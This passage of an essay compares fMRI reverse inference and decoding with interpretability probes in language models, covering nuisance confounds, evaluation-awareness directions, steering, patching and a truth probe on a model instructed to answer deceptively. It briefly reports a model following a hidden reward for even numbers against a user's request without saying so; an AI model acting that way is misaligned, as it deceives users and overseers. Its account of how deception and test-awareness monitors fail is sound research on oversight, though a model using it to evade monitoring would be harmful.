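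Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted this analysis but doubted that it justifies much of the reverse inference in the literature, because researchers rarely have earlier data from nearly the same task. They usually use reverse inference when a region is unexpectedly active in an unfamiliar task. Poldrack also disliked the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had started to appear in peer reviews, since the 2006 paper had described the practice as potentially useful for suggesting hypotheses.

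The exchange applies quite directly to AI. A developer who tests a deception probe on role-played business dilemmas learns what a high score means in those dilemmas. A monitor that runs the probe on every conversation will also score poetry, tax questions and arguments about football, where things other than deception could raise the score.

Larger databases made it easier to measure selectivity. Staff had to enter studies into BrainMap by hand. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, which automatically copies the coordinates of reported activations from published papers and counts the words in them. It treats a paper as being about pain if "pain" makes up more than one word in a thousand. The first version covered 3,489 articles, and by 2016 the database had more than 10,000.

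Work on the anterior insula, a fold deep inside the brain, illustrates the benefit. Separate studies had linked it to pain, awareness of the body, error monitoring, sustained attention and the sounds of speech, among other things. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) describes how Luke Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to compare all of these at once. Nearly every kind of task activated the region, but it was most specifically associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response. This suggests that it plays a basic role in controlling behaviour across many tasks. No single experiment could have found this, because it would have needed dozens of tasks.

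Neurosynth's size comes from using rough data. The data don't reliably show whether a reported activation was an increase or a decrease. Nichols, a co-author, listed Neurosynth's limitations in a presentation and noted that a paper can use a word often without having studied what it refers to. Neurosynth's probabilities therefore partly reflect how neuroscientists write. If they tend to mention "reward" whenever the striatum is active, the database will contain the reverse inferences it is supposed to check.

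The tasks themselves may also be misnamed. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Using the phrase assumes that the task isolates working memory. But a task that loads memory more heavily may also take more attention, and some people get upset when they can't keep up. It also tends to take longer, and because the BOLD signal adds up over time, a region that is active for longer, but no more strongly, will look more active. A region called a working memory region might respond to any of these.

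### Decoding patterns of activity

Many researchers read patterns across voxels instead of asking whether one region is active. A well-known example is the primary visual cortex, where each neuron responds best to lines of a particular tilt. *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity* (Tong and Pratte, 2012) explains that neurons with the same preference cluster in columns less than a millimetre wide, far too narrow for an ordinary scan to resolve. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong showed that a linear classifier could still identify from a scan which tilt a person was looking at, even though a voxel 3 millimetres wide covers columns of every preference and might be expected to respond equally to all tilts.

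The classifier works by pooling many slight preferences. If a voxel's average responses to two tilts differed by only 0.2 standard deviations of its noise, a classifier that used this voxel alone would be right about 54% of the time. Combining 100 such voxels with independent noise would increase the separation tenfold (the square root of 100), to two standard deviations, and raise the accuracy to about 84%.

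Kamitani and Tong thought the slight preferences came from the columns. Columns are irregular, so a voxel will by chance contain a few more neurons for one tilt than for another, and unevenly spaced blood vessels could add to the imbalance. On this view, fMRI was picking up traces of an arrangement finer than its voxels. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues found a much coarser pattern, in which preferences changed gradually across the visual cortex in line with its map of the visual field. For example, parts that respond to the area directly above the centre of gaze tend to favour vertical lines. A classifier could read the tilt from this large map without any signal from the columns.

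Both sides agreed that the classifier was right about the tilt but disagreed about what its success showed. A researcher who thought decoding reflected columns, and then failed to decode tilt from another region, might conclude that the region had no neurons selective for tilt. On the coarse-map account, the region might have many such neurons but lack the coarse map.

Whole-brain patterns are generally more selective than single regions, so decoding from them makes reverse inference more precise. Poldrack and Yarkoni report an experiment in which a classifier identified which of eight tasks a new person was doing with more than 80% accuracy. Another identified 26 task comparisons with more than 50% accuracy, where guessing would give about 4%. But such classifiers can only choose from the labels they were given, so the first would assign one of its eight labels to someone doing a ninth task,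 or to someone asleep. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* argues that researchers usually get high accuracy by accepting "high context-specificity" and have little evidence that such classifiers work at new sites or with new experimental designs.

### Choosing a probe to suit the question

AI researchers adopted the decoder, and it has the same problems in their work. Ivanova and colleagues advise them to decide what they want to know before they choose between a decoder and an encoder, and before they choose how complicated a relationship the probe can learn (its expressivity).

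A decoder of any complexity will do if the only question is whether information is present, as when doctors try to predict a disorder from a scan. But its success doesn't show that the information is explicit, since a complex enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, which doesn't recognize objects. A linear probe gives a rough idea of what the next layer could use, though only an intervention can show whether the layer does use it. If the question is how the network arranges its concepts, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, so a simple probe that succeeds is more interesting than a complicated one.

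An encoder is better for deciding between two names. The sounds of words and their grammar may be equally easy to decode from a layer, but if the sounds predict more of the layer's activity, the layer is closer to a processor of sounds. Ivanova and colleagues warn about unequal comparisons. A list of every letter in a sentence would predict a layer's activity better than a few grammatical labels, but would explain almost nothing about it.

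Even a simple probe can measure something other than the concept it is named after, because its output is a weighted sum of activations, which can mix two concepts as easily as it can isolate one.

### Two scores with perfect accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, begins with a small piece of algebra. Let T be the concept a probe is supposed to measure and N a nuisance, meaning another attribute that may be correlated with T. In restaurant reviews, T could be whether the writer liked the service and N whether they liked the food, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One probe gives the score T. Another gives T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the scores are:

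| Service | Food | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if the writer changed only the opinion of the food, the first probe's score would stay the same and the second's would change by 0.6.

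The problem is worse when T and N are correlated in the test data, as they often are. Suppose that 90% of the reviews with good service also praise the food, and 90% of those with bad service criticise it. Let α be 1.5, so that the "service" score depends more on food than on service. The score then ranks a review with bad service and good food (1.5) above one with good service and bad food (1.0). But if we randomly choose one good-service review and one bad-service review, we get that combination only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the AUROC is still 0.99. A score that measured only food would reach 0.90.

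Psychologists had this problem with questionnaires. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished two kinds of evidence that a test measures what its name implies. Convergent evidence shows that the test agrees with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that it doesn't respond to different things, even ones that often occur with the target. An anxiety questionnaire should agree with a clinician's rating of anxiety, and its score should not rise just because someone is depressed. The AUROC on ordinary test data gives some convergent evidence and almost no discriminant evidence.

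### Changing only the nuisance

Klein then looked for the problem in real probes on the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four settings. The first was service and food in restaurant reviews. The second used short biographies of surgeons and nurses, with the person's gender as the nuisance. The other two used Amazon product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation ("not", "never") or first-person wording ("I", "my") as the nuisance.

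For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 linear probes, using three standard methods at seven depths, and repeated this on three training samples. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts, so most surgeons were men and most nurses were women. In another condition, the nuisance and the target were unrelated.

The test was to edit a text so that only the nuisance changed, run the model again, and see how far the probe's score moved:

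nuisance shift = average change in score after the edit / average gap in score between the two target classes

A shift of 0 means that the edits have no net effect, and a shift of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. People had written the restaurant edits for an existing dataset. A language model wrote the others, for example by swapping pronouns and first names in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then judged every pair of texts without being told which text was edited or what was supposed to have changed, and Klein kept only edits that passed both. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, show how much a score moves when a text changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

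The table includes only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, with AUROCs within 0.01 of its AUROC. Each range runs from the least sensitive of these probes to the most sensitive.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits that passed | Nuisance shift, Qwen | Nuisance shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Opinion of the food | 86 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
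| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First person | 736 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation | 834 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

When an edit changed only the opinion of the food, the "service" score of an accurate Qwen probe moved between 54% and 83% of the way from one service class to the other. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1 to 6%. On the biographies, 65 probes distinguished surgeons from nurses equally well, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others.

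Accuracy didn't help identify the better probes. More accurate probes were sometimes less sensitive to the nuisance and sometimes more, with a rank correlation between accuracy and the nuisance shift that ran from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. Convergent evidence didn't help either, because all of the most accurate restaurant probes responded about as strongly as they should when the opinion of the service changed, including those that also followed the food.

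### Where the mixing comes from

The two Amazon settings use the same kind of reviews, and comparing them helps explain the result. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When Klein made both features equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, the probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. They had learned the correlation from their training examples. If probes absorbed whatever naturally accompanies a concept, they should have relied more on negation.

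With uncorrelated training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared. The average shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings, and fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews on Qwen. The typical change for a single restaurant review was still 0.25, but increases and decreases mostly cancelled out in the average.

Some of what remains may come from the model rather than the probe. People who have had a bad meal tend to be harsher about the waiter, and a language model may well have learned this pattern. If so, the model's own estimate of the service would change when the food gets worse, and a perfect probe for that estimate should move too. Klein's edits can't show whether the probe or the model is mixing up food and service. The directions for good service and good food in the activations do overlap considerably, with a cosine of 0.65 to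 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). But the activations were the same whether or not the probe's training data were correlated, so any mixing in the model can't account for the large difference between those two conditions.

Collecting uncorrelated data isn't always possible, so Klein also tried choosing probes differently. One rule picks the probe that does best on examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews describing good service and bad food. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, this rule lowered the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54. When Klein added candidate probes with the nuisance's direction removed, the shift fell to 0.34, and the AUROC dropped by only 0.007. Both remedies need examples labelled for the nuisance, so they protect only against nuisances someone has already identified.

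The restaurant result is the most striking but rests on the least data. Only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes met the standard for equal accuracy there, and only 86 edits passed the judges. The judges often disagreed, though where human labels existed, 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. The effect was larger when Klein used all 210 edits, so the judges' strictness doesn't seem to have created it. The human edits also changed more of the text than the placebos did, so some of the movement may reflect bigger edits. The negation edits have a different weakness, since two other language models flagged 12 to 22% of those that passed for altering the opinion or a fact, or for breaking the text.

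Klein created the 90% correlation by selecting texts, but the original biographies were similarly skewed, with men making up 85% of the surgeons and women 91% of the nurses. The study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models, mostly with activations averaged over the whole text. SAE features and more complicated probes might do better or worse.

### How the wording of a prompt changes a probe

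Labels that people can check are harder to get for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, than for restaurant reviews. Researchers usually write some prompts that announce a test and others that read like ordinary use, then subtract the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. The difference is a direction, and they score a model by how well that direction separates new examples of the two kinds. Several groups have compared these scores across models to see whether bigger models are more aware of being tested.

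Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put them around the same task texts, which gave 36 directions for each model. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different task texts were almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.9995. Two from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). Repeating the experiment with new tasks but the same wording would therefore have made any one direction look extremely reliable, even though new wording would have produced a rather different one.

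Whether awareness seemed to rise with model size also depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one pair of wordings, one announcing a test and the other for ordinary use, gave a correlation of +0.94 between size and score. With the same test announcement but a different ordinary-use wording, the correlation was −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël's design could produce either one, depending on the wording.

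Correlations across four models are usually weak evidence, but these mostly weren't noise, because they came out much the same on separate halves of the test examples. Two other families of models also produced both positive and negative correlations, though positive ones were more common in each. Noël could apply just one correction to the larger of the published studies, which covered 15 models and found that awareness rises with size. That correction lowered the study's correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56.

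To find out where the variation came from, Noël used a formula from educational testing, where examiners want to know whether a difference in marks reflects the pupils or the choice of questions:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

M is the variance between models. W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I is the variance from models responding differently to different test items, and R is the remaining variance. The number of wordings is k, and the number of sets of items is n. With one wording and one set of items, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because W was 13 times as large as I. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

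In this design, differences between models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the score, so a ranking of these models based on one wording is almost useless. The share may be this small partly because the four models are about equally aware of being tested, in which case even a good measure would show little variance between them.

The test examples also confounded testing with question format. Nearly all the comparisons used the same 400 examples, in which the "testing" items were multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" items were requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model's activations, could separate the two with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responded to multiple-choice questions would therefore have scored well as a detector of evaluation awareness. Models may still represent being tested, and Noël doesn't claim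 otherwise.

### Agreement between different methods

If a second method with different weaknesses gives the same answer, a shared nuisance is less likely to explain it. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the J-lens, which needs no labels. At each token, they added up the probabilities the lens gave to a set of words connected with a subject, such as "left", "up" and their translations. They call the logarithm of this total the subject's loudness.

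The researchers had two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solve simple mazes while reasoning in text. They trained probes on activations from many points in the reasoning to predict which of four moves the model would give if it had to answer immediately. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained at random tokens was 75% accurate at the tokens where the signal for direction was strongest and 66% accurate at random tokens. On Qwen, it was 43% and 35% accurate. Random guessing would be 25% accurate.

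Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed every direction word, such as "left" or "up", and the two tokens on either side of it, so the rise did not come only from tokens where the model was writing a direction. The probes might also have been detecting what the model was about to say, since the labels came from its own answers. So the researchers trained other probes to predict whether the goal lay to the left or right of the model's position, which they could read off the maze. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 60% at the quietest tokens to 91% at the loudest. This label isn't completely separate from the model's plans, because a model usually moves towards the goal.

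Dimofte and colleagues also measured loudness for words about the maze's layout, such as "wall". This loudness was almost unrelated to the loudness of direction words, and it didn't predict how well the direction probes worked. This is some evidence that loud tokens are not simply ones where everything is easy to decode.

The two methods agree only on where information about direction can be found, not on which direction it is. When the researchers took the lens's most probable move as its answer, it was right 27% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for Qwen, at layers where probes did far better. Both methods also start from the same activations, so they are less independent than a questionnaire and a clinician. A full comparison in the style of Campbell and Fiske would also need probes for the maze's layout that work best where layout words are prominent. The researchers tried to train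 some, but these could barely decode the layout anywhere, so the evidence covers only direction, in one kind of maze.

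## Changing the activity to see whether the system uses it

A classifier may accurately recover information from a brain region or a network layer even though nothing later in the system depends on that information. Similarly, a mechanic can tell how fast an engine is running from its sound, but muffling the sound wouldn't slow the car. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* describes this as a difference between receivers, because information can be available to the experimenter without being available to the rest of the cortex.

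The most direct test is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes too. Researchers can do this precisely in a neural network but only crudely in a person, so brain imagers often look instead for activity that predicts when people make mistakes.

### Which patterns the brain uses

In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who were trying to tell shapes apart. They could decode a shape's category from both the retinotopic cortex, a set of early visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later region that responds to objects. Decoding from the retinotopic cortex worked just as well when people answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, but decoding from the LOC worked only when they answered correctly. They concluded that people's answers depended on the pattern in the LOC and not directly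 on the one in the retinotopic cortex.

This is suggestive, but a lapse of attention could blur the pattern in the LOC and also cause a wrong answer, even if the answer didn't depend on that pattern. Williams and colleagues also linked performance only to the rear part of the LOC, not the front. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* later found that activity in the front part, but not the rear, matched how similar the shapes looked to people. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the tasks, since Williams and colleagues used very distinct categories and the later experiment used subtle differences.

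In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise a broader assumption they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The usual defence is that a linear classifier extracts only information that the next stage of the brain could also extract. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain does not use.

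One of their examples is a study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, which specialises in motion. This shows that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to which region matters more. It doesn't quite show a classifier finding something the brain lacks, since some neurons in the primary visual cortex do respond to direction. In another example, researchers failed to decode the identity of faces from fMRI in a part of the macaque brain where recordings from single neurons showed that identity was strongly represented.

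Ritchie and colleagues don't think predicting behaviour solves the problem either. A region can carry unused information that reliably accompanies the information the brain uses. This also applies to Williams and colleagues' result.

Unlike a scan, brain damage provides evidence about whether an ability depends on a particular region. A woman known as D.F. lost the ability to recognise objects by their shape after carbon monoxide poisoning, and scans showed damage to the LOC on both sides of her brain. Researchers can also disrupt a region briefly with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex below. In 2009 David Pitcher and colleagues found that pulses over part of the LOC made people worse at telling objects apart, but not faces or bodies. Pulses over one nearby region made people worse only with faces, and pulses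 over another only with bodies.

These results are good evidence that the LOC helps people recognise objects. They don't show which of its patterns matter, because a lesion or a magnetic pulse disturbs everything the region does. To test the pattern that Williams and colleagues decoded, researchers would have to change it and leave the rest of the activity alone. TMS also reaches only the outer few centimetres of the brain, and its effects spread to connected regions. Researchers can control neurons more finely with light, as they did when testing the BOLD signal in rats, but not in healthy people.

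### Ablation, patching and steering

In a neural network, researchers can make exactly the change they want. They run the model up to a chosen layer, alter the activation there, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the new output with the original.

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 1) and a researcher suspects that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stands for a concept. The amount of the concept in the activation is h·d = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. There are three common ways to change it:

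- **Ablation** removes the concept by subtracting 2.6 × d. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), which contains none of d. If the output stays the same, the model apparently didn't need that direction.
- **Patching** replaces the amount with one from another input. If a second text gives 0.5, the researcher adds (0.5 − 2.6) × d and gets (1.74, −0.68). Researchers can also patch in the entire activation from the second text. If the output changes to match the second text, the patched part apparently carried the relevant difference.
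- **Steering** adds a chosen amount of the direction. Adding 2 × d gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the amount to 4.6. This tests whether more of the concept is enough to change the output.

Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so researchers usually compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction. They also check that the output still makes sense.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues used ablation in 2021 to test what probes had found in BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. They called this method amnesic probing. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt BERT's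 predictions.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

A probe can succeed by using numbers that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so a probe with the weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. The concept affects only the first number, but steering along (1, −1) would also change the second, which the model might use for something else. Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned brain imagers in 2014 that a classifier can give a large weight to a voxel that carries no information about the task.

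The alternative is the mean difference between activations with and without the concept, which is proportional to (1, 0) in the example. Noël used this kind of direction for evaluation awareness. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from the mean difference to one that corrects for noise, as the probe above does. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering. Steering consistently worked better with directions closer to the mean difference.

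Probes may be able to steer a model well while keeping most of their accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that had a large effect on the model's output. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and they became much better for steering, especially in early and middle layers. The unrestricted probes had evidently relied partly on directions that predicted the concept but had little influence on the model.

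Steering along an ordinary probe direction sometimes works well. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* trained linear probes on activations from just before a model began writing its reasoning. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9, and steering along their directions often flipped that answer. The models' answers were apparently often determined before they wrote any reasoning.

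### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements on topics such as cities and chemical elements, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. An existing linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones using the activations at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.98.

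An SAE with 16,384 features let them split the probe's score into one part for each feature, with strength f and direction d. Leaving aside a constant, the score is roughly

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

They ranked the features by the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and then by how much a tiny change in the feature's strength would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features that line up best with the probe are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

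Then they removed groups of features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. Removing the features that ranked highly on both lists (the shared features) flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from garbled output.

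The 27% figure is favourable because it came from removing 54 shared features. Removing 16 flipped 13% of answers. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number of probe-only features flipped 8.5%. This gap is much smaller, though removing either group still flipped far more answers than removing random features.

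The table gives another comparison that helps explain the result, averaged over five runs. Each row shows the effect of removing 16 features, except the last, which shows the effect of removing the probe's whole direction.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Random features | 0.8% |
| Features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
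| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect them. Sixteen features had almost the same effect when the researchers chose them by their contribution to the score. A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by its alignment with the probe, or f × (w·d). A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. Only three of the 16 features with the largest contributions were also among the 16 with the closest alignment.

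I think the experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A feature's alignment with a probe does not reliably indicate whether the model uses that feature, but this probe had detected something that influenced the answers.

It is less clear what that something was. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features carry the signal for "True". But the model had originally answered "False" to only 90 statements, so few answers could change to "True". The intervention changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Before the intervention, the model got 40% of the statements right, when perfect deception would have scored zero, so it was following the instruction only loosely. Removing the features didn't make it more honest, since its accuracy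 fell to 33%. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and its results are about control over the words "True" and "False" more than about deception.

The method also depends on how much of the probe's signal the SAE preserves. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in computer code, where the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the signal. Removing features flipped about a third of the predictions when the probe ran on the reconstruction, but almost none when it ran on the original activations. A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction would have thought those features explained the probe's predictions.

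### Swapping one word for another

Researchers can also test J-lens readings by changing the activation. Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to swap two of them. The researchers calculate how much of each of the two directions the activation contains, exchange the amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

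One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in its activations. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model seems to have used the concept as an intermediate step. Across 50 questions that needed such a step, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

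The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals worked earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the answer.

They also tested whether the same swap would work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the activation. Swaps of number words worked badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form.

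The lens directions affected the answers much more than their share of the variance would suggest. For 90 questions with an unspoken step, the researchers made a probe direction for the concept in that step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part they could build from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Most of what the probe measured therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

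Another experiment shows that a model may use a concept for one task and not for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or give a fact that depended on it, such as the word for hello, which went from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the text. The readings alone could not show whether the model was using the word "Spanish". The experiment used only eight passages, but the difference between tasks was nearly complete.

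### Editing a description

NLAs let researchers make a change in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and they used the difference between them, Δ, to steer the model:

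new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At that strength or above, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

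The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, even though the edit hadn't added the word "odd".

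Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as changing the model's belief about what earns a reward. But without the line of code, the model always gave an odd number as requested. The steering might therefore have made it ignore the reward, without making it believe that even numbers were penalised. Asking for any number, without mentioning odd or even, would help separate these explanations. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

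Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than they test the verbalizer. The reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, so a researcher might be able to steer a model towards "mouse" with a description the verbalizer never wrote. Successful steering shows that the reconstructor can translate the edit into something the model responds to, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was correct. A useful comparison would be to edit details known to be false, such as the invented names in many NLA descriptions, and see whether those edits change the model's behaviour as much.

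### How interventions mislead

An ablation can make an important part of a network look unimportant. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score for the correct answer, and part B adds 2.5, but only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.5, so A seems to do very little, but removing both lowers it by 3.

Something like this happens in real models. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that a few attention heads, small units within the attention part of a layer, copied the right name to the output. When they removed those heads, others that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model and called it the hydra effect. An ablation that changes nothing may therefore only mean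 that another pathway was sufficient, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes.

Brains can compensate for damage too, but often through weeks or months of relearning. In the network, the backup takes over immediately, without any change to the weights. A researcher who has found the backup can also remove it in the next run and then restore everything, which is impossible with a patient.

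Patching can also cause the opposite mistake, making an unused direction look important. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this happens. In a simple example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the output but is always 0. The model gets its information about the concept by another route.

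A researcher tests the direction (1, 1), which overlaps with both numbers. They take (−1, 0), an activation without the concept, and replace its component along this direction with that of (1, 0), an activation with the concept. This adds (1, 1), giving (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never normally has, and the output changes. Because the first number only tracks the concept, the patch worked through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the concept.

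In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. Models spread concepts over many numbers, so a useful direction may well include parts that seem inactive when tested separately. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply makes it harder to say when a patch is misleading, but the arithmetic in the example still holds, so a successful patch doesn't by itself show that the model normally works that way.

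The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction makes their patch succeed, because the search will favour a direction like (1, 1) if it works. The J-lens experiments are less exposed to this risk because the researchers calculated each word's direction from other text before trying the swaps. The size of the change also matters. Removing 16 shared features in the truth experiment took away about 6% of the activation's length, but reliably getting rid of "rabbit" required adding a vector at least half as long as the activation, which could easily push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

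## Readings that have no answer key

Safety researchers particularly want to know whether a model intends to deceive its user or suspects it is being tested, but they have no independent way to check a reading of either state. Researchers who tried to use fMRI as a lie detector had the same problem.

### Lie detection in the scanner

The early laboratory results looked good. In 2005 Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take either a ring or a watch and then deny in the scanner that they had taken either. They developed their analysis on 30 people and tested it on 31 others. It correctly identified the stolen object for 28 of them, or 90%, while guessing would have been right half the time.

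That task is easier than detecting whether someone is lying at all, because everyone had taken one of the two objects and the analysis only had to decide which set of denials was false. In 2009, Kozel and colleagues scanned a group in which only some people had carried out a mock act of sabotage. Their analysis classed all nine saboteurs as lying, but also 10 of the 15 people who had done nothing.

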